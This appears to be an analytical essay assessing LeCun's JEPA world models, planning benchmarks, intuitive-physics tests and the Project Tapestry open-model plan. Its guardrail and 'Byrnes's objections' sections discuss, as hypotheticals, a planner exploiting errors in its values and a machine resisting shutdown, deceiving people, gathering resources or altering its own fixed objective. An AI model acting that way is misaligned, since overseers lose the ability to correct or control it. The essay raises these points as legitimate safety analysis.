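A planner that looks 16 steps ahead makes its first prediction from a camera image and the other 15 from its own earlier predictions. Suppose each prediction adds an error of up to $\varepsilon$ and multiplies whatever error was already there by $L$. After $T$ steps, the error is at most

$$\varepsilon\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{T-1})$$

If $\varepsilon$ is one millimetre and $L$ is 1.2, the limit is about 7 millimetres after five steps and 187 after 20. If $L$ is 0.8, it never exceeds 5 millimetres. The danger therefore depends on whether errors shrink or grow in a given situation. They shrink when a ball rolls into a bowl, because it ends up at the bottom wherever it started. With a glass at the edge of a table, they grow, because a small difference in position can determine whether it falls.

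LeCun has long used this problem against LLMs, with his formula $(1-e)^n$, but the argument would apply equally to planning with his own world model. His slides describe the model as applied "auto-regressively", which means that it takes its own output as its next input, as an LLM does. Assran and colleagues list growing errors among the main limits of V-JEPA 2-AC.

His best defence is that a planner doesn't have to rely on its predictions for long. The robot carries out one action, looks again, and replaces the prediction with a fresh image. That is a good reply, but it works equally well for LLM agents, which also keep errors under control by checking against the outside world. They run a program, read the error message and correct the code. LeCun could also say that a planner can change its first action after predicting where the tenth would lead, whereas an LLM can't take back a token.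 Reasoning models get round this by writing a draft, finding the mistake and starting again.

Taking fewer, longer steps also helps. In the two-level robot experiment, the lower model needed up to 16 predictions to look two seconds ahead, and the upper model needed one. The lower model was more accurate when predicting up to one second ahead, and the upper model was more accurate beyond a second and a half.

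But better predictions do not reliably produce better plans. *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance* (October 2026) compared how well JEPA world models predict a single step with how well they plan. The change that produced the largest gain in prediction produced the smallest gain in planning. In training, the model always predicts from a true starting point, on movements like those in its data. A planner runs it for many steps, possibly on movements nobody has ever tried. Prediction and planning were much worse where the training data were sparse.

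The search makes this worse. Suppose a planner compares 800 plans that are equally good, and the model's errors in scoring them follow a bell curve. The best-scoring plan will look about three standard deviations better than it is, because the planner chose it for its score. The more plans a planner compares, the more likely it is to find one that scores well only because of the model's errors. Assran and colleagues limited each movement to 13 centimetres partly for this reason, since the training data contained few large movements and the model's predictions for them were less reliable.

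### A change of background colour

*stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, May 2026), which LeCun co-authored, presents a set of tests for world models. It first compares several systems under familiar conditions. LeWorldModel, the small JEPA, pushed the T-shaped block into place in 94% of trials. DINO-WM, which plans with representations from a ready-made image encoder, succeeded in 92%, and a program that imitates an expert's movements without predicting anything succeeded in 75%.

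The order changed when the task was moving a simulated cube. The imitator succeeded in 84% of trials, compared with 86% for DINO-WM and 72% for LeWorldModel. This is a fairly direct test of LeCun's two kinds of agent. Planning clearly did better on the other task, but here the best planner led by only two points. TD-MPC2, which normally learns by trial and error, scored 12% and 4% on the two tasks when it had only recordings to learn from. Maes and colleagues suspect that it chose actions unlike any in the recordings and predicted their results wrongly, which would fit the argument about search.

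They then changed things that should not matter. These trials were evidently harder even without the changes, since LeWorldModel's success rate was only 50.8% before any were made.

| What changed | LeWorldModel | PLDM (another JEPA) | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50.8% | 50.8% | 20% |
| Colour of the background | 6% | 6% | 10% |
| Colour of the block | 22% | 18% | 18% |
| Size of the block | 20% | 18% | 16% |
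| Shape of the disc that pushes it | 26% | 52% | 18% |

Changing the background colour was enough to ruin the planning of both JEPAs, which counts against the claim that JEPAs ignore irrelevant detail. *Flow-JEPA*, an August 2026 study, found that other irrelevant changes to the picture also disrupted step-by-step planning, and that predicting the whole future path at once reduced the damage.

The drop in performance is understandable, because these tiny networks had learned from one scene with one background, and nothing in their training could have taught them that its colour might change. V-JEPA 2's encoder had learned from far more varied video, and its planner worked in two unfamiliar laboratories. DINO-WM, which also uses an encoder trained on a wide range of pictures, dropped less, though it started from a lower level. Wider training may well fix this particular weakness, but the improvement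 would come from more data, which LeCun's rivals can use too.

No one yet knows whether planners or VLAs cope better with changed conditions. *Do World Models Make Better Robots?*, a September 2026 survey, found that the tests best suited to showing the value of foresight are those that depend on what would happen under a different action, but that these tests rarely compare the two by having each control a robot. The survey's 34 tests of world models score predictions or generated images without any action.

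### Can language-model agents foresee consequences?

The limit LeCun attributes to LLM agents is partly a result of how developers choose to build them. An agent that receives a web page and immediately outputs a click does work as he describes. But a developer could also have the same LLM predict what each click would lead to before it chooses one.

Shibo Hao and colleagues did this in *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (2023). One copy of an LLM proposed actions, another predicted the resulting state in words, and a search program explored the most promising branches. On block-stacking puzzles, a fairly small open model used this way did a third better than GPT-4, then the leading LLM, which only wrote out its reasoning. In 2024, Yu Gu and colleagues had an LLM describe the likely result of each click on a website and score it before the agent acted. Their agent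 completed more tasks than one that acted immediately.

These agents did predict the consequences of their actions, but other studies from the same period found that they predicted poorly. Ruoyao Wang and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to predict how an action would change the state of simple text games. When something did change, GPT-4 was right at most about 60% of the time. At that rate, five predictions in a row would all be correct about 8% of the time. Hyungjoo Chae and colleagues found that leading LLMs were also bad at predicting the next web page, and that agents performed better with a model trained specifically to do this. LeCun could fairly have said in 2024 that LLMs had a weak world model at best.

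Reasoning models were better at planning than earlier LLMs. Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024, soon after its release. It solved 97.8% of ordinary block puzzles, compared with 62.6% for the best LLM not trained to reason. When the researchers replaced the words for the moves with unrelated ones, which leaves the puzzle the same, its score fell to 52.8%. It solved only about 24% of puzzles that needed at least 20 moves. So o1-preview could plan, but it struggled with long plans and relied too much on familiar wording. The systems that later did so well on ARC-AGI-3 could not rely on familiar wording.

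Digital Watch also reports LeCun's complaint that LLMs spend the same amount of computation on every answer, however hard the question. They do spend the same amount on each token, but a reasoning model can write 50 tokens for an easy question and 50,000 for a hard one.

An agent that maps states to actions may not need to look ahead if it was trained on the results of looking ahead. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a network on ten million games in which a conventional chess program had scored the moves. The network then played fast chess against people at grandmaster level by evaluating each legal move without searching through the moves that might follow. This partly supports LeCun, since the chess program had to search to produce the scores. But it also means that an agent's lack of explicit predictions is poor evidence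 that it will act without regard to consequences.

LeCun's claim holds only in a narrower form. LLM agents can predict the results of actions that people describe in words or code, but they do it slowly and at some expense. Words are poorly suited to predicting whether a wet plate will slip, and a learned model of motion should do better. Even some VLAs now include something like this. For example, π0.7 generates pictures before it moves, though it doesn't compare several possible futures.

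### Guardrails

LeCun's safety claim starts from the same search. A planner picks whichever actions have the lowest cost, and so far the cost has been the distance from the goal. LeCun adds *guardrail objectives*, which are extra costs for outcomes that people want to forbid:

$$\text{total cost} = \text{distance from the goal} + \sum_t G(\hat z_t)$$

Here $\hat z_t$ is the state the model predicts at step $t$, and $G$ is zero when that state is acceptable and large when it isn't. A robot carrying a kettle might have to choose between a three-second route that passes close to a child and an eight-second route that doesn't. If the penalty is 1 for each second and 100 for coming within half a metre of a person, the short route's total is 103 and the long one's is 8, so the robot takes the long route.

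An LLM learns from examples to refuse harmful requests, and it may comply with a harmful request unlike any of those examples. A guardrail applies to every decision, whatever the request. Engineers can also change it without retraining the world model. LeCun concludes that such a system is safe by construction, because it can only minimise its costs.

Control engineers have used limits of this sort successfully for decades. A refinery's controller can rely on a thermometer to measure the temperature it must limit, but a guardrail about people has to recognise a person in a list of numbers that a network has learned, so its reliability depends on how well those numbers represent people. Strohm and colleagues found that JEPAs can lose small objects altogether. The upper levels of H-JEPA lost track of the dot that sometimes jumped, and a robot's upper levels might lose track of a child in the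 same way. LeCun's slides put guardrails at every level, so a lower level that still represents the child could stop the robot even if the upper level had planned a route that would hit the child.

The guardrail can also fail because V-JEPA 2-AC predicts only one future. Its training penalises absolute differences, so that future is roughly the median one. If there is a 5% chance that the child will step into the robot's path, the model predicts that the child will stay put, and the guardrail adds no penalty. A careful designer would have the model predict several futures and penalise the risk, but these planners don't do that yet.

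The robot experiments described above didn't include guardrails either. The planners minimised only the distance from the goal. The limit on the length of a movement is a sensible precaution, but it applies whether or not the planner predicts a bad outcome. LeCun's claim that guardrails make a planner with learned representations safe is therefore still untested on a real robot.

### Byrnes's objections

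LeCun first set out the design in his 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. The machine's basic motives come from a part called the *intrinsic cost*, which measures its discomfort. LeCun wrote that this part "must be immutable and not subject to learning", so that the machine can't drift towards bad behaviour. The motives might include hunger (a low battery), pain (damage), curiosity, and pleasure in people's company and in their joy. A second part, the critic, learns to predict the machine's future discomfort.

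Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who works on this kind of design full time, agrees in *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023) that such a machine could be kind and controllable, but only if somebody works out what to write into the intrinsic cost. He argues that nobody knows how to do this, and that LeCun's paper passes over the problem in a few phrases. He doesn't object to the architecture itself.

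Some of the motives LeCun lists would make a machine harder to control. A capable machine that dislikes a low battery has a reason to make sure nobody can stop it from recharging, and persuading or deceiving people may be the easiest way. Leaving out hunger and pain would not be enough, because almost any goal, even one as harmless as designing a better solar cell, gives a machine reasons to stay switched on and gather resources. Leaving out curiosity might keep the machine from learning well enough to be useful.

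The kind motives pose a different problem, because someone has to define them in a form a computer can calculate. Byrnes guesses that people would watch video from the robot's cameras and score each frame on whether the robot is interacting with people and whether those people are joyful, praising it or in pain. A network would learn to give the same scores, and engineers would then freeze it and install it as part of the intrinsic cost. But if the machine strapped people into beds and kept them on heroin, and they thanked it deliriously for every dose, the frames would get excellent scores.

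Freezing the network doesn't help, because its mistakes remain. Every network gives absurd scores to some unusual inputs, and a planner searches for whatever scores best. Byrnes imagines a machine that likes watching films of happy people and discovers that a certain odd texture makes a film score even higher. The planner can also exploit errors in the critic, which has to judge plans unlike any it has encountered. As with the 800 plans, an error can make a bad plan score well, but here the error is in the machine's values. A more capable planner will be better at finding such errors.

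A defender of LeCun could reply that the intrinsic cost would take the world model's representations as input, not raw video, so a strange texture shouldn't fool it. That may remove the simplest tricks. But the world model keeps learning, so the meaning of its representations can change while the intrinsic cost stays fixed. People would also find it much harder to label a list of numbers than a video. A machine able to reprogram computers might also alter the intrinsic cost, which LeCun calls immutable, unless something outside the machine prevented it.

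LeCun replies that fears of this kind confuse intelligence with a wish to dominate, a view that also underlies his dispute with Dario Amodei over the risk of human extinction. He and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *Scientific American* in 2019 that being intelligent doesn't create such a wish any more than having horns does. They are probably right that intelligence alone doesn't create it, but Byrnes's argument doesn't depend on such a wish, because the machine he describes takes control only to help it do something else.

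LeCun also expects engineers to improve guardrails gradually, as they have with other dangerous machines. This argument is more persuasive for the products AMI has in mind than for the general intelligence it hopes to build. A planner for jet engines that can choose only between washes, routes and overhauls cannot deceive anyone, and its makers can correct a flawed objective before it does much harm. Byrnes is worried about machines that can invent technology and influence people, where the first serious mistake might be hard to reverse. He compares building them to breeding a new intelligent species, and thinks work on the rest of the design should stop until somebody knows how to make such machines care about people.

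The jet-engine planner could still exploit an error in its model. For example, it might recommend running an engine far past its usual overhaul date because the model has no records of engines that ran that long and so predicts no failure. Engineers can prevent this by penalising plans that differ too much from past practice, much as Assran and colleagues limited their robot arm's movements. But a stricter penalty makes the planner less able to solve problems nobody has solved before, which is what LeCun most wants from it.

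## What a child or a model can learn by watching

A planner depends on its world model, and LeCun expects that model to learn mostly from video. At RAISE he argued that this is possible because a four-year-old has received as much data through the eyes as the biggest LLM gets from text, and because V-JEPA models can already detect impossible events in video. The data comparison depends heavily on where one counts the bytes. The V-JEPA claim is based on experimental results, though they are narrower than it suggests.

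### The four-year-old calculation

In his April slides, LeCun starts with the text that a typical LLM trains on:

$$3 \times 10^{13}\ \text{tokens} \times 3\ \text{bytes per token} = 0.9 \times 10^{14}\ \text{bytes}$$

Someone who read 250 words a minute for nine hours a day would get through about 49 million words a year, so these 20 trillion words would take some 400,000 years. A child is awake for about 16,000 hours in the first four years, or 11 hours a day, and about a million nerve fibres lead from each eye to the brain. LeCun assumes that each fibre carries one byte a second:

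$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600\ \text{seconds} \times 2 \times 10^{6}\ \text{bytes per second} \approx 1.15 \times 10^{14}\ \text{bytes}$$

One byte (8 bits) a second is a reasonable guess. In 2006 Kristin Koch and colleagues recorded signals from guinea pig retinas and found that the nerve cells sent between 6 and 13 bits a second, depending on their type.

His other choices matter more. The table changes one of them at a time.

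| Change | Child (10¹⁴ bytes) | Text (10¹⁴ bytes) | Child ÷ text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.15 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| LLM trained on 20 trillion tokens | 1.15 | 0.6 | 1.9 |
| 300 trillion tokens of public text | 1.15 | 9 | 0.13 |
| One eye only | 0.58 | 0.9 | 0.64 |
| Child's first birthday | 0.29 | 0.9 | 0.32 |
| Vision stored as compressed video, 1 megabit a second | 0.07 | 0.9 | 0.08 |
| One byte a second from every light receptor | 144 | 0.9 | 160 |

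In 2024, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI published the estimate of 300 trillion tokens for all usable public text, which is about ten times the figure LeCun gave at RAISE for the public text on the internet. Counting one eye makes some sense because both eyes see nearly the same scene. In the last row, the data is counted at the roughly 125 million receptors at the back of each eye instead of at the optic nerve. The retina compresses the receptors' signals before they reach the nerve. The ratio ranges from 0.08 to 160, so the child's and the LLM's totals are nearly equal only because LeCun counts at the optic nerve and stops at the age of four.

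### What the numbers can support

LeCun concludes that text is too poor a source to learn from alone. According to CafeF's *Lấy ví dụ về một đứa trẻ 4 tuổi*, a Vietnamese press report from December 2026, he argues that language models will struggle to reach human intelligence if they learn only from writing, however much of it they get. That may be true, but it doesn't follow from the equal data totals for a child and an LLM. Those totals suggest that a child needs about as much data as an LLM, which is in tension with LeCun's complaint that machines need far too many examples.

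His argument works better as a point about the supply of training data. Developers have already trained LLMs on a good part of the world's text. According to the same slides, people upload 16,000 hours of video to YouTube every half hour, so a method that learned well from video would not run short of it.

But V-JEPA 2 trained on a million hours of video, some 60 times a four-year-old's waking life. At LeCun's two million bytes a second, that would be about 80 times the data in an LLM's training text. A shortage of video therefore can't be the main reason V-JEPA 2 still can't do most of what a four-year-old can. LeCun could say that it lacks memory, doesn't predict at several levels, and learned from short, low-resolution clips. Those are good explanations, but they concern the learner, which the byte count doesn't measure.

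Bytes are also a poor measure of information. A child who stares at a wall for a minute receives 120 million bytes by LeCun's count and learns almost nothing. In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) measured how much neighbouring video frames repeat one another. They had a network predict a video frame from one a fraction of a second earlier. When they also gave it 10% of the later frame, its error on the rest fell by 90%. Most of what was new in the later frame was how the camera and the objects had moved, and a few patches were enough to show that.

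LeCun accepts that video is redundant but, in The Next Web's paraphrase, considers it dense with information about how the world works. He has a point, because self-supervised learning needs data with regular repetition. Television static has no redundancy, and nobody can learn anything from it because no part of it helps predict another. The number of bytes in a stream therefore doesn't measure how much of it is new or how much a learner could get from it.

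### Blind children, kittens and chicks

Children born blind also develop common sense, so four years of vision can't be what gives it to children. In 1981 Barbara Landau and colleagues described a two-and-a-half-year-old girl, blind from birth, who could find her way around a room by routes she had not walked before, after they had led her from one spot to several others. She had built a mental map of the room, which is a world model in LeCun's sense, without any visual data.

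This is a serious problem for the optic nerve calculation, but it doesn't help the case for text, because blind children still touch things, hear them and bump into them. They tend to start reaching for objects later than sighted children do, so vision evidently helps. LeCun could replace "video" with "sensory data" and keep most of his argument, but he would have to drop the numbers.

Children also act on what they see. In 1963, Richard Held and Alan Hein tested how much this matters, using pairs of kittens raised in the dark except during the experiment. One kitten walked around a small carousel, and its movements carried the other round in a basket, so that both saw much the same things. The kitten that walked learned to judge depth, but the passenger, which had only watched, did not until it had spent some time moving about freely.

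Researchers disagree about whether this holds for machines. In a supplement to a study of video generators, Motamed (2026) writes that "the jury is still out" on whether models that only watch will eventually reach a limit that only interaction can overcome. LeCun wants a network to learn most of what it needs from video and then learn the effects of actions from a much smaller set of recordings, as V-JEPA 2-AC did, so he isn't claiming that watching is enough.

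The calculation also leaves out anything a child is born with. Some animals have useful expectations about objects before they have had a chance to learn them. In 2011 Cinzia Chiandetti and Giorgio Vallortigara let newly hatched chicks follow an object, hid it, and gave them a choice of two screens, only one of which could have concealed it. The chicks went to that screen. Human genes contain at most about 750 million bytes, less than a hundred-thousandth of LeCun's figure for the child, so they can't store much experience. But they can determine how the brain is built and what a baby pays attention to, which may greatly reduce how much the baby has to learn.

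Comparing a child with a text-only model is also somewhat out of date. Google has trained its Gemini models on images, audio and video as well as text since the first version in 2023. This weakens LeCun's description of his opponents but makes the models' poor results on physics tests more damaging, because a lack of video no longer explains them.

### Training on a child's own view

Some researchers have trained networks on video of what children see. For a collection called SAYCam, three children wore a head camera for about two hours a week between the ages of 6 and 32 months, which produced 472 hours of video. BabyView, a newer collection, has 868 hours from 34 children.

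*EgoBabyVLM* (2026) recounts that in 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of such recordings from one SAYCam child, matching the video with what people nearby were saying. The network learned to connect some words with the things they name. A follow-up, *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* (2025), used automatic transcription to get seven times as much data and extend the work to all three children.

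Physics has been harder to learn by watching. In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (Su, LeGris and colleagues, 2025), a V-JEPA model trained on SAYCam was tested on IntPhys 2, which involves telling possible events from impossible ones. It was right 50% of the time, no better than chance. Su and colleagues suggest that a learner may also need a record of its own movements.

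Their result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the network had barely been trained. In *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, Xu and Cai (2026) calculated from the published files that it had processed about 260 hours of clips, little more than half the length of the collection. Meta's original V-JEPA had processed nearly 600 times as many clips. Xu and Cai trained their own V-JEPA on BabyView for longer, but still on only about a hundredth as many clips as Meta's. Their model stayed near 50% on one physics test and reached the mid-50s on another.

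Aw and colleagues got much better results from BabyView with a different design, the Zero-shot World Model. It receives one complete frame and a tenth of the patches from another frame, taken 0.15 to 0.45 seconds later, and predicts the rest of the later frame. To do this well, it has to take the appearance of objects from the first frame and infer from the few visible patches how those objects have moved.

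The researchers could then probe the trained network by altering its input. To find the outline of a cup, for example, they shifted one patch of the cup and had the network predict the rest of the picture. Whatever moved with the patch belonged to the cup. The network was trained without any outlines drawn by people, yet it nearly matched several networks that had learned from outlines of thousands of objects.

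Aw and colleagues also tested short scenes in which a hand pushes, lifts or pulls away objects. The network's predictions were nearly always correct in almost all categories. Training on 132 hours from one child worked about as well. V-JEPA 2 also came close to 100% with its usual training, but not when the researchers trained it on BabyView.

This supports LeCun's belief that a machine can learn physics by watching, and from far less video than Meta used. It fits less well with his choice of method, because the successful network predicts pixels and minimises squared error. The network avoids most of the blur because the revealed patches show which possible future occurred. Aw and colleagues acknowledge that its predictions become blurry when the future is uncertain.

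Their physics test is also easy. A prediction counts as correct if it is closer to the true second frame than the first frame is, and the network's input includes where the hand will go. The scenes last less than half a second, and none requires remembering an object that has gone out of sight.

A child's camera also records only a narrow part of the world. The SAYCam videos come from four homes. *BabyVLM-V2* (2025) found that a model trained on them did very poorly on video from cameras worn by 923 adults at 74 sites, partly because the scenes were full of objects missing from its training videos and partly because adults see rooms from higher up. Toddlers don't have this trouble when they visit a neighbour. But 868 hours is only about 5% of a four-year-old's waking life, so these experiments don't yet show what a network could learn from a whole childhood.

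### How a model's surprise is measured

The claim that V-JEPA spots impossible events rests on *violation of expectation*, a method from research with babies, who can't say what they expect but look longer at things that surprise them. In 1985 Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman showed five-month-olds a screen that swung back like a drawbridge towards a box, hiding it. The screen either stopped when it reached the box or kept going, as if the box had vanished. The babies looked longer when it kept going, which suggests they expected the hidden box to still be there.

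Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, adapted it for V-JEPA. LeCun is one of the authors. They used pairs of videos that differed only in one impossible event, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and is gone when the screen lifts. For each pair:

1. V-JEPA receives the first few frames and predicts the representation of the frames that follow.
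2. The encoder computes the representation of the frames that really follow.
3. The difference between the two is the *surprise* at that moment.
4. The program moves two frames along and repeats the process to the end of the video.
5. It averages the surprise over each video and labels the one with the higher average as impossible.

If $\hat z_t$ is the representation predicted at time $t$ and $z_t$ the real one, the surprise is

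$$S_t = \left\| \hat z_t - z_t \right\|_1$$

V-JEPA had no training on impossible events. Random choice between two videos gives 50%.

### Which rules V-JEPA picks up

The largest V-JEPA judged 98% of the pairs correctly in IntPhys, a set of simple computer-generated scenes. It scored 66% on GRASP, which covers more rules, and 62% on InfLevel, which uses film of real objects. To examine each rule, Garrido and colleagues trained five smaller V-JEPAs on tutorial videos and compared them with 20 untrained networks.

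| Rule | An event that breaks it | Test | V-JEPA | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | An object pushed off a ledge hangs in the air | GRASP | 98% | 58% |
| Continuity | An object jumps from one place to another | IntPhys | 86% | 51% |
| Permanence | A hidden object ceases to exist | IntPhys | 86% | 51% |
| Shape constancy | A cube turns into a ball | IntPhys | 84% | 52% |
| Gravity | A dropped object doesn't fall | GRASP | 75% | 55% |
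| Permanence | A hidden object ceases to exist | InfLevel | 72% | 53% |
| Inertia | A rolling ball changes direction by itself | GRASP | 62% | 54% |

The untrained networks score above 50% on GRASP because some of its pairs differ in ways unrelated to physics. V-JEPA did no better than these networks, within the margin of error, on whether objects keep their colour, whether they can pass through one another, and whether an object moves when hit. It detects when an object has vanished or changed shape but does poorly on how objects affect each other, which is probably what matters most for a robot in a kitchen. Garrido and colleagues suggest that collisions may be too rare in the training videos, or that a learner may have to push things itself to understand them.

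They also tested VideoMAEv2, which is trained in much the same way but predicts pixels, and two multimodal LLMs, Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro. All three did only slightly better than untrained networks. The comparison with the LLMs was not quite equal, because the LLMs had to say in words which video was impossible. In 10% to 15% of cases Gemini didn't choose one, for example because it called both plausible, and these cases counted as errors.

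A V-JEPA trained on 128 hours of tutorials, about as long as the recordings of the single BabyView child, got over 70% of the IntPhys pairs right for every rule. But its training repeated those 128 hours about 2,000 times, the equivalent of 30 years of video. The type of video also mattered, as V-JEPA stayed close to chance when trained only on short clips of hand movements.

V-JEPA's lead over people on IntPhys is a reason to be suspicious of the test. On the private test videos, V-JEPA mislabelled fewer than 0.3% of pairs for each rule, while people recruited online mislabelled between 12.5% and 30%. V-JEPA presumably doesn't have a better understanding than adults of how objects behave. The people may have been careless, but the test also suits a machine unusually well, because a simulator made the two videos in each pair identical to the pixel except for the impossible event.

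### A harder test

Meta's researchers built a more difficult successor, *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025). It has 1,416 videos of about ten seconds each, with realistic lighting, textures and backgrounds. In many of them the camera turns away from an object and back again. Each scene has four versions. In one scene a silver ball rolls down a path, with or without a brick in the way, and either changes course or keeps going. The ball can keep going only if there is no brick, so a model can't succeed by learning that one sort of movement is always wrong. Meta's *Leaderboard* keeps the answers to 344 of the videos private so that nobody can train on them.

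| | IntPhys | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% |
| Cosmos, 4 billion parameters | 85.4% | 49.4% |
| VideoMAEv2 | 59.4% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-4o | – | 53.8% |
| People | – | 96.4% |

V-JEPA fell almost to chance. V-JEPA 2 did slightly better than the rest, but Bordes and colleagues reported each model's best result from about a dozen runs with different settings. When Su and colleagues tested V-JEPA 2, it scored 52%.

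The earlier conclusion about generative models needs qualifying, because VideoMAEv2's failure evidently doesn't extend to all of them. In the left-hand column, Nvidia's video generator, Cosmos, scored almost as well as V-JEPA 2 on the original test. Cosmos predicts compressed video rather than raw pixels, but LeCun would still count it as generative.

The open multimodal models of 2026 have not improved on these scores. In *PhysMRV*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked four of them directly whether each IntPhys 2 video was possible, and they scored 48–50%. One labelled nearly every video plausible. Giving the models written physical rules and descriptions of similar cases raised the scores to 50–54%.

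A related test requires a prediction instead of a verdict. It uses pairs of scenes in which objects start in the same positions but differ in a hidden property such as friction, so the outcomes differ. In *PhysMind* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 predicted both scenes correctly in 22% of pairs, about the same as guessing. The best system, which converts each video into a simulation and runs it, did so in 27%.

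These models are all older or smaller than the leading systems of December 2026. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 have risen rapidly, which is a good reason not to treat these models' results as permanent.

### Seeing what one expects

Multimodal LLMs may fail these tests because they rely too much on prior expectations. In *From Priors to Perception*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) showed GPT-4o a video in which a ball rolls past a row of dominoes without touching them and the dominoes stay up, but GPT-4o described the ball as knocking them over. In another video, the dominoes fell although the ball never reached them, and GPT-4o described the ball as transferring its energy to them.

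Zhao and colleagues built 168 test pairs of this kind, each with an ordinary event and an unexpected one. GPT-4o judged both videos correctly in 31% of pairs and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 33%, where random guessing would give 25%. Sometimes a model erred even though it could detect the relevant detail. One smaller model described a collision between a ball and dominoes, but correctly identified the gap between them when given a single frame. Another model improved from 13% to 46% after training on 660 other pairs with written reasoning that began from what was visible.

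*QuantiPhy* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for measurement. When asked for numerical answers about moving objects, models relied more on memorized facts about the world than on the video.

This fits LeCun's general complaint but points to a different cause. The models have learned, probably in large part from text, that balls knock over dominoes, and this expectation overrides what the video shows. They fail to check that expectation against the scene, a check that V-JEPA's surprise score performs.

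### Whether detecting a violation is common sense

LeCun says in his slides that V-JEPA has learned "some level of common sense". The Next Web calls it common sense, without the qualification. How far the ability counts as common sense depends partly on whether V-JEPA's surprise is caused by the broken rule.

Xu and Cai checked this by measuring surprise only in the part of the picture where the violation occurs, typically the spot where a ball should have been. With an early version of their BabyView network, the local score and the whole-video score gave different results for 43 of 150 pairs. In 19 of those, the network got the right answer only because of prediction errors elsewhere in the scene. The V-JEPA trained on SAYCam scored about 80% on continuity when they counted the whole picture, but 54% when they counted only the relevant part. The score for Meta's larger V-JEPA rose instead,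 from about 68% to 73%.

Sometimes the surprise was higher for the possible event. Xu and Cai suspect that this happens when the possible video contains a moving object and the impossible one doesn't, since movement is hard to predict whether or not it obeys physics.

Surprise is also an ambiguous measure in the small JEPA called LeWorldModel. *LeWorldModel* (2026) reports that the model's surprise rose when an object in a simulation suddenly jumped to another place. But *Two Actions from One State* (2026) found that, in one of three simulations, a change of colour raised it about as much, although colours change for ordinary reasons, such as somebody switching on a lamp, and objects never teleport. Training the network to compare the results of two different actions from the same starting point separated the two kinds of change much more clearly, which again suggests that learning about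 actions helps.

V-JEPA also benefits from being shown two nearly identical videos. For hidden objects in IntPhys, its average surprise was about 0.57 for impossible videos and 0.56 for possible ones, a smaller difference than the usual variation between scenes. A factory camera has no matching video of what should have happened. When the researchers ranked single videos by their most surprising moment instead, V-JEPA rated a possible video more surprising than an impossible one in about 19% to 30% of comparisons, depending on the rule. That was slightly better than people did, but such an error rate would produce many false alarms.

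So V-JEPA has acquired a few of the expectations that babies have, without labels or built-in rules, and LeCun's slide is fair if "some level" means that. But common sense also includes using such expectations, and a surprise score doesn't indicate what went wrong or what to do next. V-JEPA also handles only three or four seconds of video at a time, so it loses track of a ball hidden behind a sofa for longer than that. A more convincing test would be to cover a cup with a cloth for ten seconds and see whether a robot still reaches for the right place.

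## The Tapestry plan for a shared open model

LeCun's reasons for Project Tapestry concern who controls AI assistants, and don't depend on whether an LLM can ever be intelligent. He explained them most fully in a speech at the United Nations in June 2026, which *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026) transcribes. LeCun said that people already ask an assistant questions instead of going to a library, and that smart glasses will soon let the assistant hear and see what they do. He argued that every such system has biases, so if nearly all information passes through a few systems from the United States and China, other languages, values and political opinions will decline. He wants many assistants for the same reason that a democracy needs many newspapers, but most countries can't afford to build a good LLM alone.

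There is some evidence for the bias. The AI Alliance's *The week AI sovereignty became an engineering discipline*, an account of an event in New York that June, cites a 2023 study by Esin Durmus and colleagues. They found that LLMs tend to give American and European opinions, and that translating the question doesn't fully correct this. About 5% of people speak English as their first language, but about half of the text on the web is in English.

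LeCun also worries that a political decision could cut a country off from AI models. At RAISE, according to French Tech Journal, he pointed to American export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Customers use those models over the internet, so the supplier can cut off access. He has the same worry about open Chinese models, but there it is less convincing. A government can stop a company from publishing its next model, but nobody can recall parameters people have already downloaded. Users would still have a real problem, but a slower one, as their copy fell behind newer models.

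### Why a critic of LLMs wants to build one

Tapestry's model is an LLM, at least at first. Project Tapestry's Base Model Training Work Group is looking for people who have trained LLMs, and LeCun told his UN audience that he was talking about AI built around LLMs.

This is consistent with his view that LLMs are useful products. In a talk at ETH Zurich, LeCun said they are useful mainly because they accumulate "declarative knowledge", meaning facts that people can put into words. He describes the future Tapestry model as a repository of all human knowledge, and a repository doesn't need physical skills such as loading a dishwasher.

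The timing is harder to reconcile with LeCun's forecasts. The AI Alliance plans its first attempt at a leading model for summer 2027 or later, if it can find enough computers, data and money. LeCun expects LLMs to lose their central place between 2028 and 2030, so the partners might finish a competitive LLM just as the best assistants switch to another kind of model. He could answer that those assistants will still need a store of knowledge, or that the partners could train a world model in the same way, since averaging parameters works for other networks too.

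### One training round

The method comes from *federated learning*, which companies developed for phones. Wampler (2026), in *Consortium Training*, gives the example of face recognition: millions of phones improve a shared model using their owners' faces, and send back only the changes to the model. Tapestry's engineers call their version "consortium training", because they expect dozens of large computing centres instead of millions of phones. A reference document from Project Tapestry (2026) describes a round roughly as follows:

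1. A central coordinator sends every site the same model.
2. Each site trains the whole model on its own data and its own machines, for hundreds or thousands of steps.
3. The site works out how much each parameter has changed and sends those changes to the coordinator. The data stay where they are.
4. The coordinator combines the changes, updates the shared model and sends it out for the next round.

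Brendan McMahan and colleagues at Google published the simplest way to combine them, a weighted average:

$$w_{\text{new}} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_k$$

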